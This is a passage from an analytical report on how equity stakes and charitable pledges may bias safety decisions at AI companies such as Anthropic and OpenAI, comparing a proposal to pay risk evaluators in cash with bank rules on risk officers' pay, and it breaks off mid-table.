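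The trustees could have provided better evidence, since they had access to company information and held no shares. If they had written their own assessment before the board decided, and had concluded that pausing alone was pointless, financial bias would be a less likely explanation for the founders' view. Their agreement would not have been conclusive, because much of what they knew came from the company, whose board had picked the original trustees. A written disagreement would have been at least as valuable, because it would have shown the directors that people without a financial stake had reached a different conclusion from the same facts.

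## Pledges to give equity away

Each of Anthropic's seven founders held roughly $5 billion of its stock when the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026. All seven had promised to give away 80 percent of their stock, and about half of the company's employees have also pledged shares. If an alarming safety finding lowers the value of pledged shares, a charity bears part of the loss. The effect of pledges on bias therefore depends partly on whether people are as biased by a good cause's financial interests as by their own.

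### Who has promised what

Anthropic's founders made their pledge when they started the company, according to an announcement quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). Dario Amodei gave reasons for it in a January 2026 essay. He feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and thought the wealthy had an obligation to help, as *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reports. These reasons concern inequality, and Amodei did not offer the pledge as a cure for bias, so we should not blame the founders if it does little to reduce bias.

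The prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of what the founders intend (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. Any of them could withdraw their pledge without breaking a contract.

Employees' pledges can be legally binding. For most of Anthropic's history, new employees could pledge up to half of their equity to charity, and the company would add three shares for every share they pledged. According to Canelakes, longer-serving employees still get that 3-for-1 match, while newer ones get a 1-for-1 match. Some employees use donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts where donors give up their assets irrevocably but can still recommend grants. The law doesn't require these funds to pay out a minimum amount each year, so the money can stay in them for years.

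About half of the staff take part, but they have pledged less than a tenth of the stock that employees own. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock at $95 a share, which would bring in about $53 billion of matching shares. At the IPO price of $83, the pledged stock would be worth about $20 billion, compared with the $232 billion that the staff held. Someone who pledged half their equity has halved their own stake, but the staff's combined stake has barely changed.

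In a third arrangement, the company itself is the donor. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund starts with 5 percent of the company's shares. The board can add up to 2 percent more for each 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The first 5 percent came to 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the IPO price. The fund might give to established nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, for example to help with the effects of AI on jobs. It cannot use its Anthropic stock for lobbying or political giving. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so putting shares into it does not yet give them to any charity.

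The fund hardly affects personal stakes, since it only slightly reduces the part of Anthropic that other shareholders own.

The pledge may, however, give directors a new reason to care about the share price. According to a TechCrunch report that Canelakes cites, the baseline is the IPO price, so the first increase would come at about $124.50 a share. Another 2 percent of the company would then be worth more than $40 billion. If the shares were trading at $120, a director who believed in the fund's work might be reluctant to delay a launch. Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee the extra shares, because the board decides whether to add them.

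### What a founder would keep

The founders held about 1.69 billion shares between them before the listing, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Each then sold 3,378,378 shares in the IPO, a figure from Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). For an average founder, that leaves:

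(1.69 billion − 23.6 million) ÷ 7 = about 238 million shares

238 million × $83 = about $19.8 billion

The table shows what giving away 80 percent of those shares would change, assuming the charities keep the stock.

| | Before giving | After giving 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's stock | $19.8 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Charities' stock | $0 | $15.8 billion |
| Founder's loss if the value falls 10 percent | $1.98 billion | $395 million |
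| Charities' loss if the value falls 10 percent | $0 | $1.58 billion |

Until the founders transfer their shares, they can keep all of the gains and must bear all of the losses. Canelakes reports that their lock-up lasts up to a year from the listing, although it frees part of their stock after about six months.

Giving the shares away would cut a founder's loss by four-fifths, to $395 million, which is still more than 1,000 times what the reviewer with $3 million would lose. The loss would stay about the same as a proportion of the founder's wealth, because someone whose whole fortune is in Anthropic loses a tenth of it in a 10 percent fall, whether that fortune is $19.8 billion or $4 billion. The pledge could help a lot if bias depends on the number of dollars at risk. If bias depends on the proportion of wealth at risk, the founder would also need to sell some of the remaining stock and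 put the money elsewhere.

The founders have begun to sell, each receiving about $280 million in the IPO for roughly 1.4 percent of their shares. *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) presents the sales unfavorably because investors were losing money at the time, though Tangermann says it is impossible to know the founders' motives. Still, selling reduces the founders' financial bias.

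A founder can give away nearly all their shares without giving up control. Sataua explains that founders keep their say over the special voting share as long as they hold at least 2 percent of the ordinary shares they had at the IPO. For an average founder, that is about 4.8 million shares, worth some $395 million at the IPO price. A founder who kept only that minimum would lose about $40 million if the share price fell 10 percent from that level.

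Ordinary investors may dislike being outvoted by people with so little money at risk. But the 2 percent rule gives founders one less reason to hold on to their stock. If they needed a large stake to keep control, those who thought their control was important for safety could argue for postponing their gifts.

### A smaller personal stake and a larger charitable one

The argument that pledges reduce bias rests mainly on the founder's row in the table. A founder who already regards 80 percent of the shares as someone else's money has much less to gain from a reassuring test result. Pledging early may also help. Anthropic's founders pledged when their stock was worth very little, before they could get used to great wealth. Because the pledge is public, backing out would also be embarrassing.

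One objection is that a pledge changes who benefits from a high valuation, but the donor still has a reason to want one. In the table, the founder and the charities together lose $1.98 billion in both columns. Like the OpenAI Foundation's directors, a founder may care deeply about what the charities could have done with their $1.58 billion.

Anthropic's matching program makes this objection stronger. If the reviewer with $3 million in equity pledges half of it, the reviewer's own loss from a 10 percent fall in its value shrinks from $300,000 to $150,000, but the charity's loss depends on the match.

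| Company match | Stock going to charity | Charity's loss if the value falls 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 million | $150,000 |
| 1-for-1 | $3 million | $300,000 |
| 3-for-1 | $6 million | $600,000 |

With a 3-for-1 match, the same safety finding costs the reviewer and the charity a combined $750,000. The pledge reduces the reviewer's own loss by $150,000 but adds a $600,000 loss for the charity. If the reviewer values a dollar for the charity at least a quarter as much as a dollar of their own, their incentive to protect the company's value is at least as strong as it was before the pledge.

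Each dollar that the reviewer gives up puts four dollars into the charity, so the match is worth taking only for someone who values a charitable dollar at about 25 cents or more. By this arithmetic, a pledge does not weaken the incentives of people generous enough to make one. A tax deduction or the wish to impress colleagues could, however, persuade someone who cares less about the charity to pledge.

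However, this reasoning assumes that charitable gains affect people's judgment of a test result as strongly as they affect the decision to donate. A person might calmly decide to give away millions and still, when reading an ambiguous result, be swayed mostly by the money they will keep. The pledge would then reduce bias even though the total money at stake had grown.

### Experiments on cheating for others

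In *Self-Serving Altruism?*, Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2013) ran three experiments in which participants could earn more by overstating how well they had done on a task. People cheated more when other participants shared the gains, and more still as the number of beneficiaries grew. They also seemed to feel less guilty about cheating when others benefited.

This result needs support from other researchers. Harvard University revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies.

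*White Lies* (Erat and Gneezy, 2012) describes an experiment that suggests the same conclusion. One participant privately learned the result of a die roll and reported a number to a second participant, who used the report to choose a number. If the second participant chose the true result, both received $20. If a lie misled the second participant, the payments changed in ways that the experimenters varied.

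| Effect of a successful lie on the liar | Effect on the other person | Participants who lied |
|---|---|---|
| Gains $1 | Loses $5 | A little over a third |
| Gains $1 | Gains $10 | About half |
| Loses $1 | Gains $10 | About a third |

In the first two rows, participants gained the same dollar by lying, but more of them lied when it also helped someone else. In the last row, about a third lied even though it cost them money. Removing the personal gain reduced lying but did not come close to ending it.

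An unmatched pledge moves a gain from one person to another instead of adding a second beneficiary, so neither experiment quite fits it. Klein, Thielmann and colleagues tested a closer case in *Between Me and We* (2017). Participants tossed a coin in private and reported the result, so they could lie to win a reward. Across six versions of the game, the researchers gradually reduced the participant's own share of the reward and increased the benefit to others by the same proportion. Personal profit and the benefit to others both affected how much people cheated, but personal profit mattered more.

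If bias at an AI company works similarly, a founder who gives away 80 percent of their shares would become less biased, but by less than the drop in their personal stake suggests. A 3-for-1 match might cancel some of the improvement because charity receives much more than the employee gives up. That prediction is tentative because these experiments also involved small sums and deliberate lies. A good cause may affect sincere bias even more, because someone who wants to believe a model is safe does not have to feel dishonest.

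### The argument from shared donation goals

One Anthropic employee, discussing the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's decision to accept equity in the company, has argued that a person's own shares add very little bias. The employee has made a binding pledge of half their equity and expects to donate most of the rest. They accept that having charitable money in Anthropic's stock is a source of bias. But many colleagues plan to give to similar causes, and their combined shares are worth far more than one person's, so the employee would have about 99 percent of the same charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed without owning any stock.

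The numbers support this. Together, the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges, the matching shares and 80 percent of the founders' stock would be worth nearly $250 billion at the IPO price. A 10 percent fall in the price would reduce that total by about $25 billion. If only 1 percent of the total went to causes that a particular employee values, those causes would still receive about $2.5 billion. The $6 million from the reviewer's matched pledge would be less than a quarter of 1 percent of that amount.

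But the argument covers only the charitable motive. The reviewer who pledged half of $3 million would still personally lose $150,000 if the shares fell 10 percent, whatever their colleagues donated. The employee also denied being influenced by personal wealth, saying they had never noticed their equity affecting them when they argued inside the company for steps that would cost it money. They added that someone whose actions depended much on their shares would put more effort into reducing their taxes.

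Another participant in the discussion replied that people are not aware of everything that affects their decisions, so failing to notice a bias is poor evidence that it is absent. The employee agreed that outsiders had good reason to be skeptical. The participant's reply seems right, because a person who sincerely believes a biased conclusion, like some of the advisers Gneezy and colleagues studied, will not notice the bias. The point about taxes is somewhat better evidence because it concerns behavior, but a busy person can neglect their taxes and still find good news about the company a little too convincing.

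If the employee is right about shared goals, one person's refusal of equity would do little about the charitable part of the problem. Someone who never worked at Anthropic could have the same bias if they cared about the causes its donors plan to support. The shared interest in Anthropic's valuation would shrink only if many donors sold their pledged stock and moved the proceeds into other assets.

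Critics might answer that people rarely feel a $25 billion loss shared by thousands of organizations as keenly as a $150,000 loss from their own savings. Results from Klein and colleagues give this some support. If the critics are right, giving up personal equity helps more than the employee thinks, even when the charitable incentive stays almost the same.

### How often donors keep such promises

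The best-known precedent for the founders' promise is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010. Signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills, but the pledge is not legally binding. Fore mentions critics who complain that most signers have not yet followed through.

*The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), a report by the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, covers 22 American signers who had died. Only nine had kept the promise to give away at least half of their wealth, counting both lifetime gifts and bequests, though some estates of the other thirteen were still being settled. Chuck Feeney, who made $8 billion from duty-free shops, was the only one to give everything away before dying.

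This record is at best a rough guide to what Anthropic's founders will do. They promised 80 percent, which is harder to reach than half, and their fortunes have grown very quickly. But they made the promise before they were rich, and they work among people who take giving seriously. Many of the signers who died were also much older than Anthropic's founders when they signed, so they had less time to give.

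Suppose an average founder had a 40 percent chance of giving the full 80 percent and would otherwise keep everything. On average, that founder would bear about $1.3 billion of the $1.98 billion loss from a 10 percent fall. This estimate probably understates the pledge's effect, since people who break such promises usually give something.

A pledge's effect on financial bias depends mostly on whether the founders expect to keep it. A founder who believes the money is already promised may feel little attachment to it, whatever other billionaires have done. But the founder may become more attached to it as the date for giving gets closer. Some supporters of the pledge want to press the founders to make it legally binding while they still mean to give.

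A binding promise to hand over the shares in ten years would protect the charities if the founders changed their minds, but it would leave the charities exposed to Anthropic's share price until then. If the founders instead gave the shares soon and the charities sold them, neither group would have a stake in the stock. The lock-up currently prevents this for most of the founders' shares, but it will not for long.

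### Charities that expect the money

Nonprofits are already preparing for donations from AI companies. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) cites a widely shared estimate that wealth from leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Most of this money will take time to arrive, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, but says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe."

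The amounts can also change within days. TechCrunch estimated that the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match were worth $156 billion on the first day of trading. By the following Monday, the same calculation gave $144 billion, according to Canelakes. A charity that hires staff or starts programs based on expected gifts could run short of money because of a bad week on the stock market.

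Expected gifts can also bias their recipients. A charity that is waiting for $10 million of Anthropic stock would lose $1 million if a safety finding cut the company's value by 10 percent. The resulting bias matters much more at a research group that assesses AI risks, or at a grantmaker that decides which critics of AI companies can afford to keep working, than at most other charities. It would do little harm at an organization that hands out mosquito nets, because nobody relies on it to judge AI models.

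Such a group may also worry about offending its donors. The founders have not named recipients, and employees with donor-advised funds can recommend a different charity next year. A research group that publishes an alarming report about Anthropic could therefore lose a grant even if the share price does not move. Some donors would admire the report and give more. But the group can't know that in advance, and it may play down a finding without quite noticing.

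Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested early in Anthropic. They also formed Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion to causes including global health and AI safety. According to AsiaOne, a spokesperson said the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Unless the nonprofit has sold the stock, the amount it can give still depends on Anthropic's value.

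Like the OpenAI Foundation, charities and grantmakers could reduce their exposure by selling shares. Selling would also protect them from a crash, which is a good reason for most charities to do it anyway. But it would not remove the fear of offending a donor who might give again. Organizations that judge AI companies could limit that fear by raising enough money elsewhere to survive without gifts from AI staff. Donors could help by committing several years of funding in advance and giving up any say over whether it continues.

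## The proposal to pay safety evaluators in cash instead of equity

An employee who pledges half their shares to charity still owns the other half. In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI alignment, proposed the simpler remedy of paying risk evaluators in cash, so that their pay would not change with the company's valuation. Risk evaluators are the people whose job includes judging whether an AI system is safe to build or release.

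### Scholl's argument

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (Scholl, 2024) is only a few paragraphs long. Scholl suspects that alignment is a hard problem, but thinks that even if it proves easy, companies still have to get the basics right and mostly fail to. The way they pay evaluators is his main example. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nearly all staff at AI companies, including those who decide whether new models are safe, receive a large part of their pay in equity.
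2. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models.
3. Anyone whose job is to sound the alarm therefore risks a huge personal loss by doing so, which is an extreme conflict of interest.
4. The company could avoid this conflict simply by paying those people in cash.

A reviewer who holds $3 million of equity in the company would lose $300,000 if a finding cut the company's value by 10 percent. If the company had instead paid the reviewer the same amount in cash over the years, the finding would cost the reviewer nothing.

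### How well the argument holds up

Companies still pay their staff as Scholl describes. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report that credits Business Insider, puts Anthropic's staff costs for the third quarter of 2026 at more than $1.7 billion, including $1.1 billion in equity. Google DeepMind's job listings have also offered equity, but its staff get shares in Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. If a delay that would cut Anthropic's value by 10 percent cut Alphabet's by only 1 percent, a DeepMind reviewer with $3 million in Alphabet shares would lose $30,000.

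The claim that equity would lose value is most convincing in the case Scholl describes, where a company stops building and releasing models altogether. Most safety findings lead to much smaller steps, such as another round of tests or a two-week delay that investors never hear about. But a finding that could stop a launch usually starts as an ambiguous test result, and an experienced reviewer can often guess where it might lead.

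Scholl assumed that a large personal stake distorts judgment. In a later discussion, a defender of cash pay supported this assumption by arguing that people are so bad at measuring AI risk that it will rarely be obvious in a given case that much is at stake, and that even honorable people tend to rationalize when the evidence is unclear. This fits what Gneezy and colleagues found about advisers who had room for an excuse, but it doesn't show how large the distortion is. The Anthropic employee who defended holding equity thinks it accounts for a tiny fraction of the pressure on their judgment, and if that is typical, cash pay would achieve little.

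The proposal's main weakness is that paying evaluators in cash from now on would not affect the shares they already own, and Anthropic's employees hold an average of $44 million each in shares. The company would also have to make evaluators sell their existing shares, but the lock-up after its listing prevents most of those sales until well into 2027.

An evaluator who holds no equity can still be fired. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluation group that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. Whoever is right, the firings might make colleagues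 more careful about what they say, however the company pays them.

Evaluators can also use their cash to buy shares in other AI companies. Scholl has said that people with influence over risk assessments should ideally avoid these shares too, though he acknowledges that this is hard when AI makes up so much of the stock market. He considers such shares a smaller problem than equity in the evaluator's own employer, because an evaluator usually has far more influence over their employer's value than over another company's.

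### The case for letting evaluators keep equity

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, replied to Scholl with the strongest objection he knew of. If evaluators own as much equity as their colleagues, a warning that could shut down the company costs them a lot of money. That makes the warning more credible, because people don't usually give up their savings over a weak suspicion. Evaluators on the same terms as everyone else may also seem less like members of a rival "AI safety" tribe. Their colleagues would then feel some loyalty to them and might be more willing to accept a decision that hurts the company.

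Another participant objected that an evaluator should estimate the risk objectively, and the company should then respond as it had decided in advance for that level of risk. If the response depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, or how much the warning cost them, the participant argued, the company's process for managing risk is broken. Greenblatt agreed, but did not expect companies to have a process that good. He also thought it would be somewhat tricky to specify the right responses in advance, even under favorable conditions.

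Greenblatt thinks much depends on whether evaluators fail to raise the alarm or raise it and are ignored. Equity makes the first problem worse and might help with the second. Suppose, for illustration, that evaluators look at 100 worrying test results, of which 20 reflect a real danger and 80 are harmless, and that owning equity makes them more reluctant to warn in both cases.

| | Evaluators with equity | Evaluators on cash pay |
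|---|---|---|
| Real dangers they warn about | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Harmless results they warn about | 4 of 80 | 12 of 80 |
| Share of their warnings that are right | 75 percent | 57 percent |
| Share of their reassurances that are wrong | 9.5 percent | 5.6 percent |

A warning from an evaluator with equity is stronger evidence of danger, in line with Greenblatt's objection. But evaluators with equity miss twice as many dangers as those without it, and their reassurances are less reliable. They might still be the better choice for a company that ignores most warnings, but a company that investigates every warning would do better with evaluators who own no shares. AI companies release most of the models they build, so they issue many more reassurances than warnings, and the reliability of reassurances probably matters more.

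Greenblatt also thought there would be a good case for giving evaluators equity if they were all incorruptible altruists. They would judge honestly despite the money and could point to their losses when they warned people. However, a sacrifice is less impressive from someone known not to care about money. Given what he knew about AI companies, he concluded that the companies should pay evaluators in cash.

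Owning shares may make an evaluator's warning more credible inside the company, because the evaluator can tell colleagues that a delay will hurt everyone's shares, including their own. But people outside often suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful, so an employee who owns shares may look like a salesperson. The Anthropic employee who defended equity had once seriously considered giving up all of theirs, mainly so that the company would have somebody visibly free of financial bias in a crisis.

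Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity* (Mills, 2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. His resignation post drew more than 115 million views.

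Coxon gained credibility in two ways by giving up equity. His warning was costly to him, as Greenblatt's objection requires, and he could emphasize that he no longer had a stake. An evaluator who has always received cash cannot do the same. Coxon still owned equity in his previous employer, OpenAI, and a warning about Anthropic alone might have helped that investment. But he warned about the whole industry and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors.

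### What cash pay would cost

Young companies often pay in equity because they are short of cash. In the 2024 discussion of Scholl's proposal, one participant estimated that the large AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. At the upper end, replacing the equity for 1,000 people would cost:

$900,000 × 2/3 × 1,000 = $600 million a year

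Others replied that OpenAI could almost certainly raise that much, since it was reportedly losing $5 billion a year already. They also pointed out that Scholl's proposal applied only to evaluators, a small part of the staff. If evaluators were 5 percent of the 1,000 employees, the cost would fall to $30 million.

The amounts have grown since then, but equity is still about two thirds of the total. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives the average cost of an Anthropic employee as $106,920 a month, or about $1.28 million a year. About $830,000 of that is equity, if the third quarter was typical.

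| | Equity to replace per person | Cost for all staff | Cost for 5 percent of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum estimate, 2024 | $600,000 | $600 million | $30 million |
| Anthropic, 2026 | $830,000 | $4.4 billion | $220 million |

According to Kabir, Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion. At that pace, paying everyone in cash would take about 10 percent of a year's revenue, and paying only the 265 evaluators in cash would take 0.5 percent, or about $220 million. Revenue is not spare cash, and Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the same period. But a company can sell shares to investors and give evaluators the proceeds. At the IPO price, raising $220 million would take about 2.7 million shares, or less than 0.02 percent of the company. Each of the seven founders sold more shares than that in the IPO.

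The proposal would cost OpenAI somewhat more relative to its size. Its stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, so replacing equity with cash for 200 evaluators, or 5 percent of its staff, would cost about $300 million a year.

Deciding on a fair cash amount is harder. Companies generally record equity at its value when they grant it, but employees accept it partly because they hope it will grow. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026. A reviewer who swapped $3 million of equity for cash in February would have missed a gain of about $9 million, before dilution. The reviewer would also have avoided the risk of a crash, but few people at Anthropic would have seen the swap as equal pay.

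The company could offer evaluators extra cash to make up for the equity they give up. Even if it paid two dollars for each dollar of equity, the total would be about 1 percent of revenue. A smaller premium would mostly attract people who doubted that the company would keep growing, since anyone who expected the shares to rise sharply would prefer a job that paid equity. That might make evaluators more skeptical than their colleagues, though not necessarily more accurate.

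### Who counts as an evaluator

Scholl's post begins by discussing nearly all AI company staff and ends by discussing risk evaluators, and one reader asked whether these were the same people. Another replied that the evaluators were a much smaller group, most obviously company leaders, safety staff and "red-teamers," who attack a model to find its faults. A different participant said they would feel safer if no technical or policy employees had equity, because many more people could then look at a problem without a financial reason to dismiss it.

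To apply Scholl's proposal, a company would have to write down who judges risk and who decides whether to launch. That record might be useful, but the proposal would make it harder for employees to move between jobs with and without equity. An engineer who spent a year testing models would give up a year of equity, and one who expected to return to an engineering job with equity would still have a reason to care about the share price. The company would also need a rule for people with indirect influence, such as the engineers who build the tests.

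Executives are the most important case because they can launch a model despite an evaluator's warning. Changing their annual pay would make little difference. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that most of Amodei's $18 million in 2025 pay was stock. But Fore put his existing holding at about $19.9 billion, so a 10 percent fall in Anthropic's value would cost him around 110 times that year's pay.

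If a company paid its safety evaluators in cash while executives kept their equity, the evaluators' reports might be more accurate, but the launch decision could remain just as biased. The main benefit would be that executives could no longer rely on a biased evaluator's reassurance and would have to overrule any warning themselves. This would matter more if evaluators sent their reports directly to the board.

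Paying safety evaluators in cash could also help Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested," so it already accepts that some people who oversee it should have no stake in it. If the evaluators owned no shares either, the trustees could get at least one account of a model's risks from people who would not lose money by reporting them.

### Why Joe Carlsmith accepted equity

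Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent years studying the dangers of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In late 2025 he left to help Anthropic design Claude's character. Carlsmith believes the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future. Scholl asked him why he was comfortable taking equity.

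Carlsmith conceded that equity could bias a safety evaluation and lead an employee to favor shareholders' interests over the world's. He thought refusing equity would largely solve this problem, although someone on a cash salary may also avoid making trouble. He saw some value in showing the public that he had no financial conflict of interest, but cared more about whether he was actually biased.

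But the amount was too large for him to turn down lightly. He wanted the money partly to donate and partly for personal reasons, including financial security, the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, and the ability to help his family and perhaps raise children. He decided to accept the equity for now and to reconsider if his role or his view of the downsides changed. He planned to manage his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left Anthropic or its shares lost value.

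Carlsmith also distinguished four policies that people often confuse. The table shows how each would apply to an evaluator who costs Anthropic the average $1.28 million a year, including benefits and payroll taxes.

| Policy | Evaluator's yearly pay | Employees who still have a stake |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for everyone | $1.28 million in cash | None, after they sell their existing shares |
| Cash for safety staff at equal total pay | $1.28 million in cash | Executives and other staff |
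| Lower pay for safety staff | Perhaps $450,000 in cash | Executives and other staff |
| Voluntary refusal of equity | $450,000 in cash for those who refuse | Executives, other staff, and evaluators who accept equity |

Scholl proposed paying safety staff in cash instead of equity, and Carlsmith read him as wanting to keep their total pay equal. Carlsmith was unsure which policy or norm would be best overall, but he worried that lower pay would push strong researchers with only some interest in safety toward jobs that make models more powerful. Voluntarily refusing equity has a similar problem, because an evaluator who gets nothing in return takes a pay cut of about 65 percent.

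Carlsmith's own choice suggests that few people would refuse voluntarily. He takes the danger of AI very seriously and admits the conflict, yet he took the money for ordinary, understandable reasons. Most of his colleagues probably have the same reasons and think about the conflict less. Those who do refuse are likely to be the people whom money influences least, so their refusals would remove less bias than the same number of refusals by typical employees.

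His plan to reconsider also has a weakness, because an employee who asks later whether their shares are affecting their judgment will have a financial reason to answer no, and a stronger one if the shares have risen in value. It would be safer to decide in advance what would make them sell, such as taking a job with a say in whether to release a model.

### How equity can keep people quiet

Equity can also give a company power over people who have already left. On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the ban existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

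Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) notes that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, and that many accept a lower salary to get it. A reviewer with $3 million of vested units could have lost all of it by criticizing OpenAI after leaving, ten times the loss from a 10 percent fall in the company's value.

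Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign. He had quit in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. By refusing, he accepted losing equity that made up 85 percent of his family's net worth.

After the report appeared, Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. His statement, reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, apologized for the clause and said he had not known about it. Documents that Vox published the following week made his claim not to have known harder to believe. According to Gizmodo, Altman and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had reportedly signed some of the documents containing the equity terms. OpenAI had given some departing employees only a week to decide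 whether to sign.

OpenAI then began releasing most former employees from their promises not to criticize it, but other restrictions remained. In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped organize an open letter in which current and former AI company staff asked for more freedom to raise concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that his only specific allegation in the accompanying press coverage was about a Microsoft product, and Microsoft denied it. The letter suggested a possible reason, that agreements with their employers still stopped people from saying more.

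Some former staff became more openly critical. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve of them asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission. Anyone bound by the old agreement could have risked their equity by saying such things. We can't tell how many of the twelve would have stayed silent under those terms.

The exit agreements mostly affected people who knew what they thought and had a reason not to say it, so the agreements are not an example of sincere bias. They could still make other people's judgments worse, because colleagues, directors and the public have less information when people who leave over safety cannot explain why.

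Cash pay would have weakened this threat considerably, because salary paid years ago is much harder for a company to take back. A company could still offer departing staff a large payment for their silence, but they could refuse it without losing anything they had already earned.

### No known adopter

As of December 2026, no leading AI company was known to pay its safety evaluators in a form that does not depend on its valuation. Anthropic asks job applicants about its stock going to zero, which may affect whom it hires, but the people it hires still receive equity.

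One reader of Scholl's post argued that the proposal looks so easy to carry out that a company's failure to adopt it could reveal something about its priorities. The cost estimates support this up to a point, because a company that can pay its average employee more than $1 million a year can probably afford to pay a few hundred evaluators in cash. But companies may have worried, like Greenblatt, about separating evaluators from their colleagues. Evaluators may also have wanted equity themselves, especially while its value was rising so quickly. A company could find out what its evaluators prefer by offering them a choice between equity and a somewhat larger amount of cash, and it could publish how many took the cash.

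## Bank risk officers, outside evaluators and other ways to separate pay from valuation

Since the 2008 financial crisis, banks have followed a milder version of Scholl's proposal. Before the crisis, traders and executives could earn large bonuses from investments that looked profitable until they collapsed, and risk managers often failed to restrain them. Regulators responded partly by changing how banks pay the people who check those risks.

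### What the bank rules require

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the world's large economies, adopted principles on bank pay in April 2009 and more detailed standards that September. Under these rules, the pay of risk and control staff must not depend on the business they oversee. Someone outside that business must set their pay, and the bank must judge them mainly on how well they do their own jobs. The bank must also pay enough to attract experienced people.

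European Union law made similar rules binding. It requires a bank's board or pay committee to oversee the pay of senior risk officers directly. Under European Banking Authority guidelines, most of a control officer's pay should be fixed. So if a risk officer stops a trading desk from buying more mortgage bonds, the head of trading can't cut the officer's bonus in return, and the officer loses nothing when the desk earns less.

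These rules allow banks to pay staff in bank shares, and generally require it for senior staff. Under EU law, people whose work has a large effect on a bank's risks must take at least half of any sizable bonus in shares or similar instruments. They must also wait four years or more for at least 40 percent of the bonus, and the bank can reduce the unpaid part if things go wrong. These rules also cover heads of risk. Regulators wanted senior staff to lose money if their decisions hurt the bank years later.

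The amounts are small by the standards of AI companies. Suppose a risk officer earns a salary of €300,000 and a bonus of €100,000, half of it in shares. Even if the officer had to keep every share for five years, the holding would be worth about €250,000. A 10 percent fall in the bank's value would then cost the officer €25,000, or one month's salary. The AI reviewer with $3 million of equity would lose $300,000 if their company's value fell by the same percentage.

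Banking is a precedent for separating risk officers' pay from the results of the business unit they oversee, but not from the whole company's valuation. This works fairly well at a large bank, where refusing one trade hardly moves the share price. At a company like Anthropic, nearly all the revenue comes from one family of models, so the business an evaluator oversees is almost the whole company. Applying the bank principle there would arguably rule out paying evaluators in company shares, even though banks allow it.

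### Do banks with powerful risk officers lose less?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US banking groups that held 78 percent of the country's banking assets in 2007. They scored each group's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009, combining six measures:

- whether it had a chief risk officer, responsible for risk across the whole group
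- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five highest-paid executives
- the officer's pay, leaving out stock and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

Their main measure of danger was tail risk, which they defined as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days each year. It averaged 4.7 percent across the sample. The table shows how much lower tail risk was for a bank whose score was one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical gap between a bank and the average.

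| Comparison | Reduction in tail risk |
|---|---|
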